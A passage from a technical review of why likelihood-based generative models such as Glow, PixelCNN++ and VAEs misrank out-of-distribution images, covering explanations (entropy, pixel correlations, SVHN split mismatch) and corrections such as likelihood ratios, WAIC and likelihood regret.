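| Schirrmeister and colleagues | Glow | 0.088 | 0.983 |
| Schirrmeister and colleagues | PixelCNN++ | 0.126 | 0.979 |
| Kim and Yoon | ResFlow | 0.026 | 0.997 |

The table can't be used to rank the models, because their networks and training differed. It does show that the reversal appears in results from 2018 to 2026 and is nearly complete each time. The apparent success in the last column comes from the same ordering, since the models assign higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs whichever dataset they trained on.

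### Volume, training time and averaging

Glow's log-likelihood is the log-density of the vector z plus the log-determinant, or volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the terms separately. SVHN had a slightly lower log-density than CIFAR-10, as an out-of-distribution dataset should, but its volume term was so much higher that its total log-likelihood exceeded CIFAR-10's.

There was already a reason to distrust the volume term: maximizing it makes z more sensitive to small changes in the pixels, which many older training methods penalize because such changes are usually noise. To test whether the term was responsible, Nalisnick and colleagues built a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They replaced the layers that scale and shift pixel values with layers that only shift them, and kept the convolutions, whose volume depends only on their weights. Although the volume term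 produces the effect in ordinary Glow, SVHN still got the higher likelihood when the term was constant.

Stopping the training early would not have helped, because SVHN's likelihood stayed above CIFAR-10's throughout training. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different starting weights left the gap almost unchanged, so one unlucky training run was not the cause.

### The variance argument

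Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the data. They took a point x₀ and approximated the log-likelihood around it by a quadratic:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the slope at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Let q be the distribution of SVHN images and p* that of CIFAR-10 images. Averaging the formula over each dataset and subtracting removes the constant. If both datasets have their mean at x₀, the slope term vanishes as well, which leaves

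E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_q − Σ_p*)]

where Σ is a dataset's covariance matrix and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. In one dimension, suppose the model is a Gaussian with variance 1, so that its curvature is −1, and fits its training data perfectly. Outliers with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 get an average log-density that is ½ · (−1) · (0.25 − 1) = 0.375 higher than the training data's. They cluster near the peak, where the density is greatest.

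For the constant-volume Glow, the curvature reduces to squares of the convolution weights with a minus sign. Summed over all positions in the image, the pixel variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. Inserting them gives

difference ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian over z and each α comes from the weights for one channel. No term can be negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. In the words of Nalisnick and colleagues, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance.

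This explains why the effect occurs in only one direction and why an ensemble does not remove it. It also explains why a Glow trained on ImageNet, the dataset with the highest variance, assigns much higher likelihood to SVHN images than to ImageNet images, and modestly higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Pulling pixel values towards mid-grey raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, as the formula predicts.

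The assumptions are considerable, though:

- The means are only roughly equal. For a single pixel value they differ by up to 38 levels out of 256, and the standard deviation in CIFAR-10 is only a little over 60 levels.
- The derivation treats both covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels.
- A quadratic is accurate only near x₀, and Nalisnick and colleagues themselves call the approximation crude.
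- The derivation leaves out how the shifts, which neural networks compute, change with the pixels. Without that dependence the flow is linear and the model is simply a Gaussian.
- The result applies to constant-volume flows and not to ordinary Glow.

The formula gives the correct sign, but the spread of individual pixel values can explain only a small part of the gap. With the figures above, a model that treats every pixel value as an independent Gaussian with CIFAR-10's variance would give SVHN an advantage of only about 0.13 bits per dimension, assuming equal means and even variances across the image. Ordinary Glow gives SVHN an advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension.

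### Entropy and divergence

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, propose an explanation that needs no quadratic approximation. It starts from two standard definitions. The entropy H(q) = −E_q[log q(x)] measures how varied and unpredictable the images from q are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how badly a model p fits them:

KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x)] − E_q[log p(x)]

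The first term on the right is −H(q). Rearranging gives

E_q[log p(x)] = −H(q) − KL(q‖p)

In bits per dimension, where lower is better, a dataset's average score is its entropy plus its divergence from the model. Only the divergence depends on the training data, so a dataset that the model fits badly can still score better than the training data if its entropy is low enough.

A small example shows how this can happen in a perfect model. Suppose the training distribution consists of a million busy patterns that equally share 99.9% of the probability and ten plain patterns that equally share the remaining 0.1%. Each busy pattern has a probability of about 0.000001 and each plain one 0.0001. An outlier source that produces only the plain patterns, all equally often, has an entropy of 3.3 bits and a divergence of 10.0 bits from the model. These add up to 13.3 bits, the negative log-likelihood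 of each plain pattern under the model, compared with 19.9 bits for each busy pattern. The model therefore assigns every plain pattern about a hundred times the probability of any busy one, even though it generates a plain pattern only once in a thousand draws on average.

Nalisnick and colleagues' measurements allow a rough version of this calculation for the real datasets. Their Glow trained on SVHN gives the SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, which can serve as an estimate of SVHN's entropy. The Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives the same images 2.389, so the difference, about 0.33, estimates the mismatch between house numbers and the CIFAR-10 model. That model gives CIFAR-10's own images 3.464, about 1.41 above SVHN's entropy. The house numbers' simplicity therefore lowers their figure by 1.41 relative to CIFAR-10's, while the mismatch raises it by only 0.33. They end up 1.075 bits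 per dimension lower, which means the model rates them likelier. Over a whole image, the mismatch still adds up to about 1,020 bits, which is compatible with a model that practically never generates a house number.

These are estimates because nobody knows the true entropies. Each Glow's score on its own dataset is that dataset's entropy plus the model's error, which can be large. PixelCNN++ achieves 2.92 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, so the small Glow's 3.464 exceeds the true entropy by at least 0.54, more than the whole estimated mismatch. If 2.057 is also too high for SVHN, the true divergence between house numbers and the CIFAR-10 model is larger than 0.33 by the same amount. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem did not measure the two terms, citing the difficulty of estimating entropy in high dimensions.

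Average log-likelihoods also do not determine how often an individual outlier has a higher likelihood than an in-distribution image, but Chebyshev's inequality gives a lower bound. If the log-likelihood of a random outlier exceeds that of a random in-distribution image by μ on average, with a standard deviation of σ, the outlier has the higher likelihood with a probability of at least 1 − σ²/μ². When μ is three times σ, that is at least 8/9. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the measured AUROCs give the frequency directly. Under Glow, the house number has the higher likelihood in more than 90% of random pairs.

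If house numbers never occur among CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model of CIFAR-10 would give them zero probability. The divergence would then be infinite and would outweigh any difference in entropy. A perfect model can still fail in the toy example because the plain patterns occasionally occur in the training distribution. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the observed likelihoods on house numbers therefore point to imperfect fit as part of the problem. In that case, a sufficiently good model could overcome the entropy difference, and it remains unclear why the divergence from real models is so small.

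An experiment by Kim and Yoon also supports the role of entropy. They added faint random noise to the SVHN images, which raises their entropy, and the AUROC of a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose almost to 1. The noise may have increased the divergence too, so the experiment does not isolate the entropy term. That term cancels on average when a detector subtracts a second model's log-likelihood, which is the idea behind likelihood ratios.

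### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, trace the small divergence to the way flows process images. Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist largely of coupling layers. Each of these layers splits the pixel values into two groups, leaves one group unchanged, and uses it to transform the other:

y_change = (x_change + t(x_id)) · exp(s(x_id))

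A neural network computes the shift t and the log-scale s from the unchanged group x_id. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term, so training favours large scales. But a large scale magnifies what remains after the shift, and a large z has a low density under the Gaussian. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only where −t accurately predicts the pixel values the layer transforms.

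Suppose a pixel value is 0.50 and the network predicts 0.48 from its neighbours. The layer can stretch the error of 0.02 by a factor of 50 before it reaches 1, which adds ln 50, or 3.9 nats, to the log-likelihood. In a busy part of the image, where errors of 0.2 are normal, the layer can stretch only by a factor of 5, which adds 1.6 nats. The difference is 2.3 nats, or 3.3 bits, for one pixel value. House-number images contain large patches of even colour, so their pixels are easy to predict. This explains why the SVHN advantage appeared in Glow's volume term. In the constant-volume Glow, good predictions can raise the likelihood only by making z smaller.

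Predicting a pixel from its neighbours does not require recognising what the image shows. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the shifts inside a RealNVP trained on ImageNet and found that these shifts reproduced CelebA faces as accurately as ImageNet photographs. They identified a second mechanism by having the layers predict one half of an image from the other. The first layer predicted poorly, but the later layers reconstructed the missing half almost perfectly, even when a flow trained on clothing was given digits. Since no network could infer the top half of an unfamiliar digit from the bottom half, the first layer must have encoded information about one half in the other, and the later layers used that information.

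Changing the architecture tests this explanation more directly than looking inside the layers. Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed the networks that compute s and t so that they could no longer just copy their input. In another experiment, they made information pass through three layers before it could return to the same part of the image. On CelebA vs SVHN, both changes improved the likelihood ranking, but SVHN still scored slightly higher. The mechanisms therefore seem to be causes, though not the only ones.

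A flow can nevertheless separate the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to maximize the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and minimize that of SVHN, and it did both. Ordinary training only maximizes the likelihood of the training images. They also prove that for any density and any finite set of outliers, another density matches the first on every training image and is arbitrarily high on the outliers. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so the architecture determines the density a flow learns away from the training images.

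Schirrmeister and colleagues measured how much of the likelihood these local features explain. They subtracted from each pixel value the mean of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, estimated the probability of each difference, and summed the log-probabilities over the image. Although this crude score doesn't model objects, its rank correlation with Glow's likelihood exceeded 0.83. The likelihoods from a small Glow limited to 8 × 8 patches correlated above 0.95 with those from a full Glow.

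They also combined pairs of images through their Fourier transforms, taking the amplitudes of the spatial frequencies from one image and the phases from the other. People recognize such a mixture as the image that supplied the phases. The likelihood Glow assigned to the mixture had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of images sharing its amplitudes, and below 0.05 with that of images sharing its phases. The model's score therefore depends on how much fine and coarse variation an image contains and almost not at all on what it depicts.

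Glows trained separately on CIFAR-10 and SVHN rank images by likelihood almost identically, with a rank correlation above 0.96. So the near-perfect AUROC of SVHN-trained models at detecting CIFAR-10 is not evidence that they have learned what house numbers look like. A detector that flagged the busier of two images would also do well on that task and fail when the datasets are swapped, as these models do.

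Glow captures information about objects, but this information contributes little to the total likelihood. The model outputs part of its representation at each of three scales, from fine to coarse. Schirrmeister and colleagues scored images using only the contribution of the coarsest scale, a 4 × 4 grid. This raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929, without retraining the model or using any outliers.

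PixelCNN, VAEs and ResFlow also show the reversal but do not use coupling layers, so coupling layers cannot be the whole explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues only conjecture that their findings extend to other kinds of flow. The reliance on neighbouring pixels probably does apply to other models, and it is part of PixelCNN's definition. This reliance also connects the two accounts, because smooth images have low entropy, and a model that has mainly learned smoothness assigns high likelihood to smooth images even when they come from another dataset.

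### WAIC and a failed replication

Choi and colleagues tried to repair the order by measuring how much separately trained models disagree. They trained five Glows on CIFAR-10 with different starting weights and scored each image by the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

WAIC(x) = E_θ[log p_θ(x)] − Var_θ[log p_θ(x)]

The score uses the mean and variance of the likelihoods across the five models, and a low score marks an outlier. Because all five models were trained on CIFAR-10, their likelihoods should agree on similar images, but may vary on other kinds of images because of random differences between training runs. The reported AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN was 1.000, compared with 0.075 for a single model.

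The result puzzled Choi and colleagues. High-dimensional distributions hold nearly all their probability in a region called the typical set, which may not include the point of highest density. For a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, this set is a thin shell about 55.4 from the origin. Glow places SVHN closer to the origin than CIFAR-10, and in experiments with plain Gaussians, WAIC and the likelihood were both highest at the origin, so WAIC should have accepted SVHN. A score that directly measured distance from the shell reached only 0.744. Choi and colleagues observed that distance from the origin varied more between the five models for SVHN images than for CIFAR-10 images. This describes why WAIC worked in their ensemble, but not why it should work in general.

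The formula suggests that the result could be fragile. In Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow, the datasets differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, which is about 2,290 per image in natural logarithms. Because the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a standard deviation of only 48 between models on SVHN (about 0.02 bits per dimension), with a negligible one on CIFAR-10, would cancel that difference. Small differences in how the models train could decide whether the ensemble disagrees by that much.

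*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), which Nalisnick wrote with three of the earlier co-authors, reports a failed attempt to reproduce the result. With five Glow models, the WAIC scores of SVHN images overlapped with those of CIFAR-10 or lay above them, so the score could not identify SVHN as the outlier set. The group also tried the other paper's optimizer and its rule for stopping training, but neither made a difference. The reported AUROC of 1.000 is therefore weak evidence for the method, since another group could not reproduce it with the same type of model and the same number of copies.

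Later fixes have been more modest or have relied on outside knowledge. In Kim and Yoon's comparison on one ResFlow, a compression-corrected score reached 0.794 and a likelihood ratio 0.851. Their own method, which reached 0.992, adds noise to each test image before computing the likelihood. It adds more noise the less the image resembles any CIFAR-10 training image, as measured by a network pretrained on ImageNet. But the resemblance alone scored 0.995, and giving the flow just the noise, scaled the same way, scored 0.994. On this pair, then, the detection comes from the pretrained network, and the flow does not improve it.

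### The mismatch inside SVHN

*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (Xiao, Zenn and Bamler, 2023) shows that the official training and test splits of SVHN, the source of the outliers in this benchmark, follow different distributions. The paper compares random sets of 10,000 images by the Fréchet Inception distance, which uses the means and covariances of features from a pretrained network and is lower for more similar sets. Two sets from the SVHN training split were 3.3 apart, but a set from the training split and one from the test split were 16.7 apart. For CIFAR-10, both distances were 5.2.

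SVHN's test split seems to contain the same kinds of image as its training split, but a larger share of easy ones. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN gave the test images fewer bits per dimension than the training images, whereas test images normally get slightly more. The mismatch hardly affected classification, which probably explains why nobody had noticed it. Mixing the two splits and dividing them again at random removed it.

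Nalisnick and colleagues took their outliers for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from SVHN's test split, which is easier than its training split. House numbers drawn from both splits would probably show a somewhat smaller reversal. On SVHN vs CIFAR-10, the difference between splits makes the detector look better than it is, because the easier test images are in-distribution. The difference also affects the entropy estimate. A Glow trained on the training split does not fit the test images ideally, so its 2.057 bits per dimension overestimate their entropy and the mismatch of 0.33 is too low. The difference between splits cannot have created the reversal, which also occurs without house numbers, when a model trained on ImageNet scores CIFAR-10.

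### Why the classifier is not fooled in the same way

The MSP is usually higher for CIFAR-10 images than for SVHN images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues tested in 2018 reached an AUROC of 0.850 against SVHN, and Choi and colleagues list 0.899 for ODIN. As usual, the classifiers were trained with labels and the generative models were not.

The most likely reason is the cancellation in Bayes' theorem that keeps the MSP from measuring how rare an image is. Smooth colour makes an image more predictable under every class, whether truck, bird or frog. If smoothness raises the density under each class by the same factor, that factor cancels, even if it is as large as 2³³⁰⁰. A real classifier does not compute these densities, but its training does not push it to raise one logit in response to smoothness that all classes share. Its confidence depends instead on evidence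 for particular animals and vehicles, and a house number usually contains little of that.

An experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this reading. They trained a RealNVP on CIFAR-10 features from a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. SVHN then had a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10, and the AUROC was 0.73. The score was still a likelihood, and the features had 1,792 dimensions, more than half as many as the pixels, so the order most likely changed because the features reflect what an image shows.

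A classifier that ignores most of the image can be confident about unfamiliar images. Choi and colleagues imagine one that solves its task perfectly by looking only at the first pixel. It would be confident about any dataset whose first pixels look familiar, even if the rest of each image did not. Ordinary classifiers are less extreme, but an AUROC of 0.850 means that in 15% of random pairs the house number gets a higher MSP than the CIFAR-10 photograph.

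## Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST: when background pixels dominate

Generative models trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, assign higher likelihood to MNIST's handwritten digits than to clothing. The same kind of reversal occurs with house numbers, but the cause is easier to see here because much of each image is plain black. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST that averaged 2.92 bits per dimension on clothing and 1.64 on digits. Over 784 pixels the difference is about 1,000 bits, so a typical digit is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely under the model as a typical garment. Using likelihood to detect the digits as out-of-distribution gave an AUROC of 0.091.

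An image's log-likelihood correlated strongly with its share of zero-valued pixels (0.85). The digits with the highest likelihood were mostly 1s, and the garments with the highest likelihood were mostly sandals, both of which leave most of the frame empty.

Inside a black area the next pixel is almost certainly black, so it adds almost nothing to the image's total negative log-likelihood in bits. Suppose a black pixel adds 0.1 bits, a clothing pixel 5 bits, and a pixel in the stroke of a digit 7 bits, because the model never trained on such shapes. A garment that fills half the frame then averages 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.55 bits per pixel, and a digit that fills a fifth of it averages 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 7 = 1.48. The model therefore assigns the digit a higher likelihood, although its strokes are harder to predict. For the digit to reach 2.55, each stroke pixel would have to add more than 12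 bits, whereas a uniform guess among 256 values adds only 8.

### Subtracting a background model

Ren and colleagues came to the problem from genetics. They wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that a classifier had not trained on, and found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C, a general statistic that says little about the species. They treat black pixels as the same kind of nuisance. An image, they assume, consists of background pixels x_B and semantic pixels x_S, which carry the patterns specific to the training data, and the two parts arise independently:

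p(x) = p(x_B) · p(x_S)

Only the second factor should count for detection. Nobody has labelled the pixels, however, so the method removes the first factor indirectly:

1. Train a PixelCNN++, p_θ, on the clothing images.
2. Corrupt a copy of the training images by replacing each pixel, with probability μ, by a random one of the 256 values.
3. Train a second PixelCNN++ of the same design, p_θ₀, on the corrupted copy. An optional penalty of strength λ on large weights helps to keep this background model from memorising details.
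4. Score each test image by the difference between the two log-likelihoods, and flag it if the difference is low.

With the factorization above, the score is

LLR(x) = [log p_θ(x_B) − log p_θ₀(x_B)] + [log p_θ(x_S) − log p_θ₀(x_S)]

The corruption should destroy the shapes of shirts and shoes but leave the background recognisable. Both models then predict the background about equally well, so the first bracket is close to zero and the semantic part remains. The subtraction runs over all pixels, so nobody has to label each pixel as background or semantic.

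In the example, suppose the background model, like the main one, needs 0.1 bits for a black pixel and 7 for a stroke pixel, but needs 6 instead of 5 for a clothing pixel. The garment then takes 3.05 bits per pixel under the background model and 2.55 under the main one, so it scores 0.5 bits per pixel, or 392 bits over the image. The digit takes 1.48 bits per pixel under both and scores zero. Ren and colleagues observed a similar pattern, with digit scores clustered around zero and clothing scores mostly positive.

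The first bracket can't vanish completely, though. At μ = 0.3, three in ten pixels in the background model's training data are random, so a perfectly fitted background model gives a black pixel in a black area a probability of only about 0.70, while the main model gives it nearly 1. Each black pixel would then add about half a bit to the score. Digits have more black pixels than clothing does, so this remainder would wrongly raise their scores more. The effect was evidently too small to change the result on MNIST, and pixel-by-pixel maps show that the score came mainly from the garments and strokes.

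### The ratio against the classifiers

In single training runs, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.091 to 0.996. Over ten runs, the likelihood averaged 0.089 and the ratio averaged 0.994, or 0.973 without the weight penalty.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained LeNet, a small convolutional classifier, on the ten kinds of clothing, where it reached 92.3% accuracy. The Mahalanobis method in the table fits a Gaussian to the classifier's last-layer activations for each class and measures how far an image's activations lie from the nearest Gaussian. The last column gives the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 80%.

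| Detector | Uses class labels | AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | no | 0.994 | 0.1% |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.942 | 8.8% |
| MSP, trained for even probabilities on corrupted images | yes | 0.904 | 13.9% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | yes | 0.857 | 24.0% |
| ODIN | yes | 0.752 | 43.2% |
| Softmax entropy | yes | 0.746 | 44.8% |
| MSP | yes | 0.734 | 50.6% |
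| WAIC, five PixelCNN++ models | no | 0.221 | 91.1% |
| Likelihood | no | 0.089 | 100.0% |

The corrected generative score beat every softmax-based score without using labels. ODIN's gain over the MSP was only 0.018, well below the reported standard error of 0.069. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) lists a lower figure for ODIN on this pair, 0.697, and credits it to Ren and colleagues. The table in Ren and colleagues' paper has 0.697 for the DNA sequences and 0.752 for the images, so the lower figure is probably a copying error.

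The Mahalanobis distance reached 0.942 with the same small network, so I don't think the table shows that classifiers in general do poorly on this pair. The activations held information that the MSP misses, as they did with Hendrycks and Gimpel's abnormality module. Choi and colleagues report 0.941 on this pair for the variational information bottleneck, another classifier-based score, which measures how much information the classifier's compressed code contains about an image.

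The lead did not carry over to colour images. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Ren and colleagues' ratio corrected the reversal, raising the score from 0.095 to 0.930, but the MSP scored 0.910, ODIN 0.938 and the ensemble of 20 classifiers 0.946. These differences are smaller than the ratio's standard error of 0.042, so no method was clearly best on this pair. In the same experiments, WAIC scored only 0.146 on this pair with five PixelCNN++ models, whereas Choi and colleagues had reported 1.000 with five Glows.

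### Choosing the noise level

The ratio depends on two settings, μ and λ, more than the headline result suggests. Ren and colleagues tried μ at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and λ at 0, 10 and 100. They picked the combination that best separated clothing from the printed letters of notMNIST, so they didn't use MNIST to choose the settings. In most of the ten runs, the best combination was μ = 0.3 and λ = 100.

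For one run, they report the AUROC on notMNIST for all nine combinations. Six are below 0.5, and the best is 0.798. So a detector that was nearly perfect on digits was mediocre on letters, even with settings chosen using those letters. Plain likelihood, without any correction, reached 0.920 on notMNIST with the VAE that Choi and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST, though the different model may explain part of the gap.

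A developer without any outliers could tune on simulated ones. Ren and colleagues made some by corrupting 2% of the pixels in clothing images and used them to choose μ = 0.1 and λ = 100, which gave an AUROC of 0.958 on MNIST. They conclude that the settings are easy to tune. But in their table the same settings gave an AUROC of 0.414 on notMNIST, worse than guessing, so the conclusion seems to hold for digits and not for letters. The scale of the input also had an effect. When they rescaled pixel values to run from −1 to 1 and trained for longer, the AUROC on MNIST was 0.936.

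### Why low density was never the right test

Ren and colleagues present the ratio as a correction for background statistics. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the ratio is justified even without that rationale. They distinguish two tasks that the literature tends to conflate. Outlier detection means deciding whether an input is unusual for the training distribution, and low density is a sensible sign of that. The benchmarks, however, require a detector to decide whether an input came from the training distribution or from another one, such as MNIST. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this second task is the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x), not the density p_in(x) alone.

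The one-dimensional Gaussian example from the variance argument shows how far apart the two scores can be. With a shared mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 for the training data and 0.5 for the outliers, the ratio is

p_out(x)/p_in(x) = 2 · exp(−1.5 x²)

which is greatest at zero and exceeds 1 wherever x is within 0.68 of zero. The best possible detector flags the very region where the training data are densest. Its AUROC is 0.705, and flagging low density gives 0.295. Now let the outliers have a standard deviation of 2 instead. Flagging low density becomes the best rule, with an AUROC of 0.705. The training distribution is the same in both cases, so no improvement in modelling it could tell a developer which rule to use.

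Later experiments support this. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports no strong association between a generative model's quality and its ability to detect outliers. In one test, detection even improved steadily as the experimenters made a Gaussian model cruder.

Zhang and Wischik then redescribe the existing methods as ratios with different stand-ins for p_out. Plain likelihood uses a constant, which was Bishop's assumption. Ren and colleagues use corrupted clothing images. Serrà and colleagues use a file compressor, which assigns high probability to whatever it can store in few bits. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) applies a complexity-corrected ratio to diffusion models. Softmax entropy H(x) also fits, with a reference proportional to exp(H(x)) · p_in(x), although Zhang and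 Wischik say they know of no work on what such a distribution would look like.

As in the last example, we can turn almost any positive score into a ratio by multiplying p_in by the score and calling the product the reference. So being able to write a method as a ratio is no evidence that it works. The argument does show that no detector is best against every kind of outlier, because the best ranking changes with p_out.

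Choi and colleagues argued for density models on the grounds that p_out is unknown. A classifier trained to separate normal data from anomalies needs examples of the anomalies in advance, which they call a severe flaw when anomalies are rare or come from an adversary. Zhang and Wischik argue that the density model has the same problem, since it relies on a constant reference that nobody has checked. I think they are right, but the Neyman–Pearson guarantee for a ratio holds only when the reference is the true p_out. In the Gaussian case, a developer who expects outliers with a standard deviation of 2 when the real ones have 0.5 gets an AUROC of 0.295, the same as with plain density. Zhang and Wischik leave open how to choose a reference that works against many kinds of outliers.

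### Estimating the ratio with a classifier, and changing the reference

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, show how much depends on that choice. They also avoid generative models altogether. They mix equal numbers of in-distribution images, labelled y = 1, and reference images, labelled y = 0, and train an ordinary binary classifier to tell them apart. Because the two labels are equally common, Bayes' theorem gives

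p_in(x)/p_ref(x) = p(y = 1 | x)/p(y = 0 | x)

An output of 0.9 thus means the image is nine times as dense under the training distribution as under the reference. The method needs a second set of images but no clothing labels. As the reference, Zhang and colleagues used 300,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection, converted to greyscale for this pair. They added the training images to the reference so that it would cover them, and added a little noise to both sets, which made the results more stable from one pass through the data to the next. The AUROC on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST was 0.973.

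They then replaced the photographs with random crops of the training images, enlarged to full size. Crops keep the local texture of a garment but often lose its overall shape, so the ratio should in theory isolate shape. LSUN in the table is a set of scene photographs.

| Benchmark pair | AUROC, broad photographs as reference | AUROC, crops as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST | 0.973 | 0.731 |
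| CIFAR-10 vs LSUN | 0.973 | 0.370 |
| CIFAR-100 vs LSUN | 0.838 | 0.950 |
| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.879 | 0.982 |

With crops as the reference, the score on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST is no better than the AUROC of 0.734 that Ren and colleagues measured for the MSP with a different network, and on CIFAR-10 vs LSUN it ranks the images the wrong way round. On CIFAR-100 vs LSUN, however, crops are the better reference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their crops represent local texture incompletely. That may be true, but it would not explain why the better reference changes between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Results with compressors vary as much. The same Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST detected MNIST with an AUROC of 0.997, 0.841 or 0.493, depending on which of three image formats Serrà and colleagues used for the correction.

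A reference can also be unsuitable for the method used to estimate the ratio. Ren and colleagues' baselines include a binary classifier that separates clothing from corrupted clothing. In principle it estimates the same kind of ratio as their two PixelCNN++ models, with corruption rates of up to 0.1, but its AUROC on MNIST was 0.455. This is probably because random pixels are easy to spot, so the classifier can solve its training task by looking only for noise, and a clean digit contains none. Zhang and colleagues also describe this risk, and they add noise to both sides to avoid it.

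### Likelihood regret

VAEs need a different remedy. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, applied Ren and colleagues' ratio to VAEs and got 0.924 on Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST but only 0.265 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. They attribute the low score to the VAE's narrow hidden code, which forces it to smooth over the background and so weakens the pixel-level contrast between two models that the ratio depends on.

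Their own score uses one VAE and compares it with itself. The method first computes the usual lower bound on the log-likelihood of a test image. It then keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the encoder by gradient steps to raise the bound for this one image, and computes the bound again. Likelihood regret is the improvement:

LR(x) = bound with the adjusted encoder − bound with the trained encoder

The trained encoder already produces nearly the best codes for a garment, so the improvement is small, but it produces poor codes for a digit, leaving more room for improvement. On Fashion-MNIST vs MNIST, the AUROC was 0.988, compared with 0.201 for the same VAE's likelihood. The extra computation took less than 0.3 seconds per image, about as long as the likelihood estimate itself.

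Adjusting only the encoder is essential. When Xiao, Yan and Amit adjusted the decoder as well, the AUROC fell to 0.124, presumably because a VAE can fit any single image, in-distribution or not, if all its weights can change.

They interpret the regret as a log ratio of two likelihoods, which would group it with the other methods, but it fits there less well than they suggest. With the decoder fixed, both terms are lower bounds on the log-likelihood of the image under one model. Their difference measures how far the trained encoder falls short on that image, and the image's own likelihood, including the contribution of its black pixels, largely cancels. The regret uses the variable gap between bound and likelihood as its signal, although the same gap is a nuisance when ranking images by the bound. The calculation involves no second distribution of images, and instead assumes that outliers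 are images for which the encoder produces poor codes.

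## One CIFAR-10 model, twelve test sets: from plain colours to noise

House numbers and handwritten digits both received too high a likelihood, but two benchmark pairs are too few to tell which kinds of image cause the problem. In a 2020 paper, Serrà and colleagues trained a Glow and a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and scored the same twelve test sets with each. Two of the sets are synthetic, one made of images filled with a single random colour and the other of noise images in which every pixel value is random. The others include FaceScrub, which contains faces, and TrafficSign, which contains photographs of German road signs. All images were 32 × 32 pixels, and greyscale images had three identical colour channels.

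The table gives the AUROC when low likelihood marks an outlier. The rows run from highest to lowest average likelihood under PixelCNN++. The last column uses the size of the image after lossless compression as the outlier score, without a generative model.

| Test set | Glow | PixelCNN++ | Compressed size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| Omniglot | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
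| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 |
| CIFAR-10, test split | 0.564 | 0.506 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 | 0.483 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 | 0.414 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.643 | 0.452 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| TrafficSign | 0.609 | 0.599 | 0.356 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Likelihood ranks the first five sets almost completely backwards and does little better than guessing on the other photographs. It reliably detects only noise, which the MSP also detected well in Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 test.

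Serrà and colleagues compared every set with CIFAR-10's training images, whereas most papers use held-out ones, so the table includes a row for CIFAR-10's own test split. A generative model fits its training images slightly better than new ones, so Glow scores 0.564 even on test images from the same distribution. Its score on CIFAR-100 is barely higher, at 0.582.

### Likelihood follows file size

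The order of the rows suggests that plain images get higher likelihood than busy ones. Serrà and colleagues tested this on images of controlled complexity. They took random noise, averaged it over blocks of 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and so on up to 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarged the results to full size. Glow's likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, from raw noise to a single colour.

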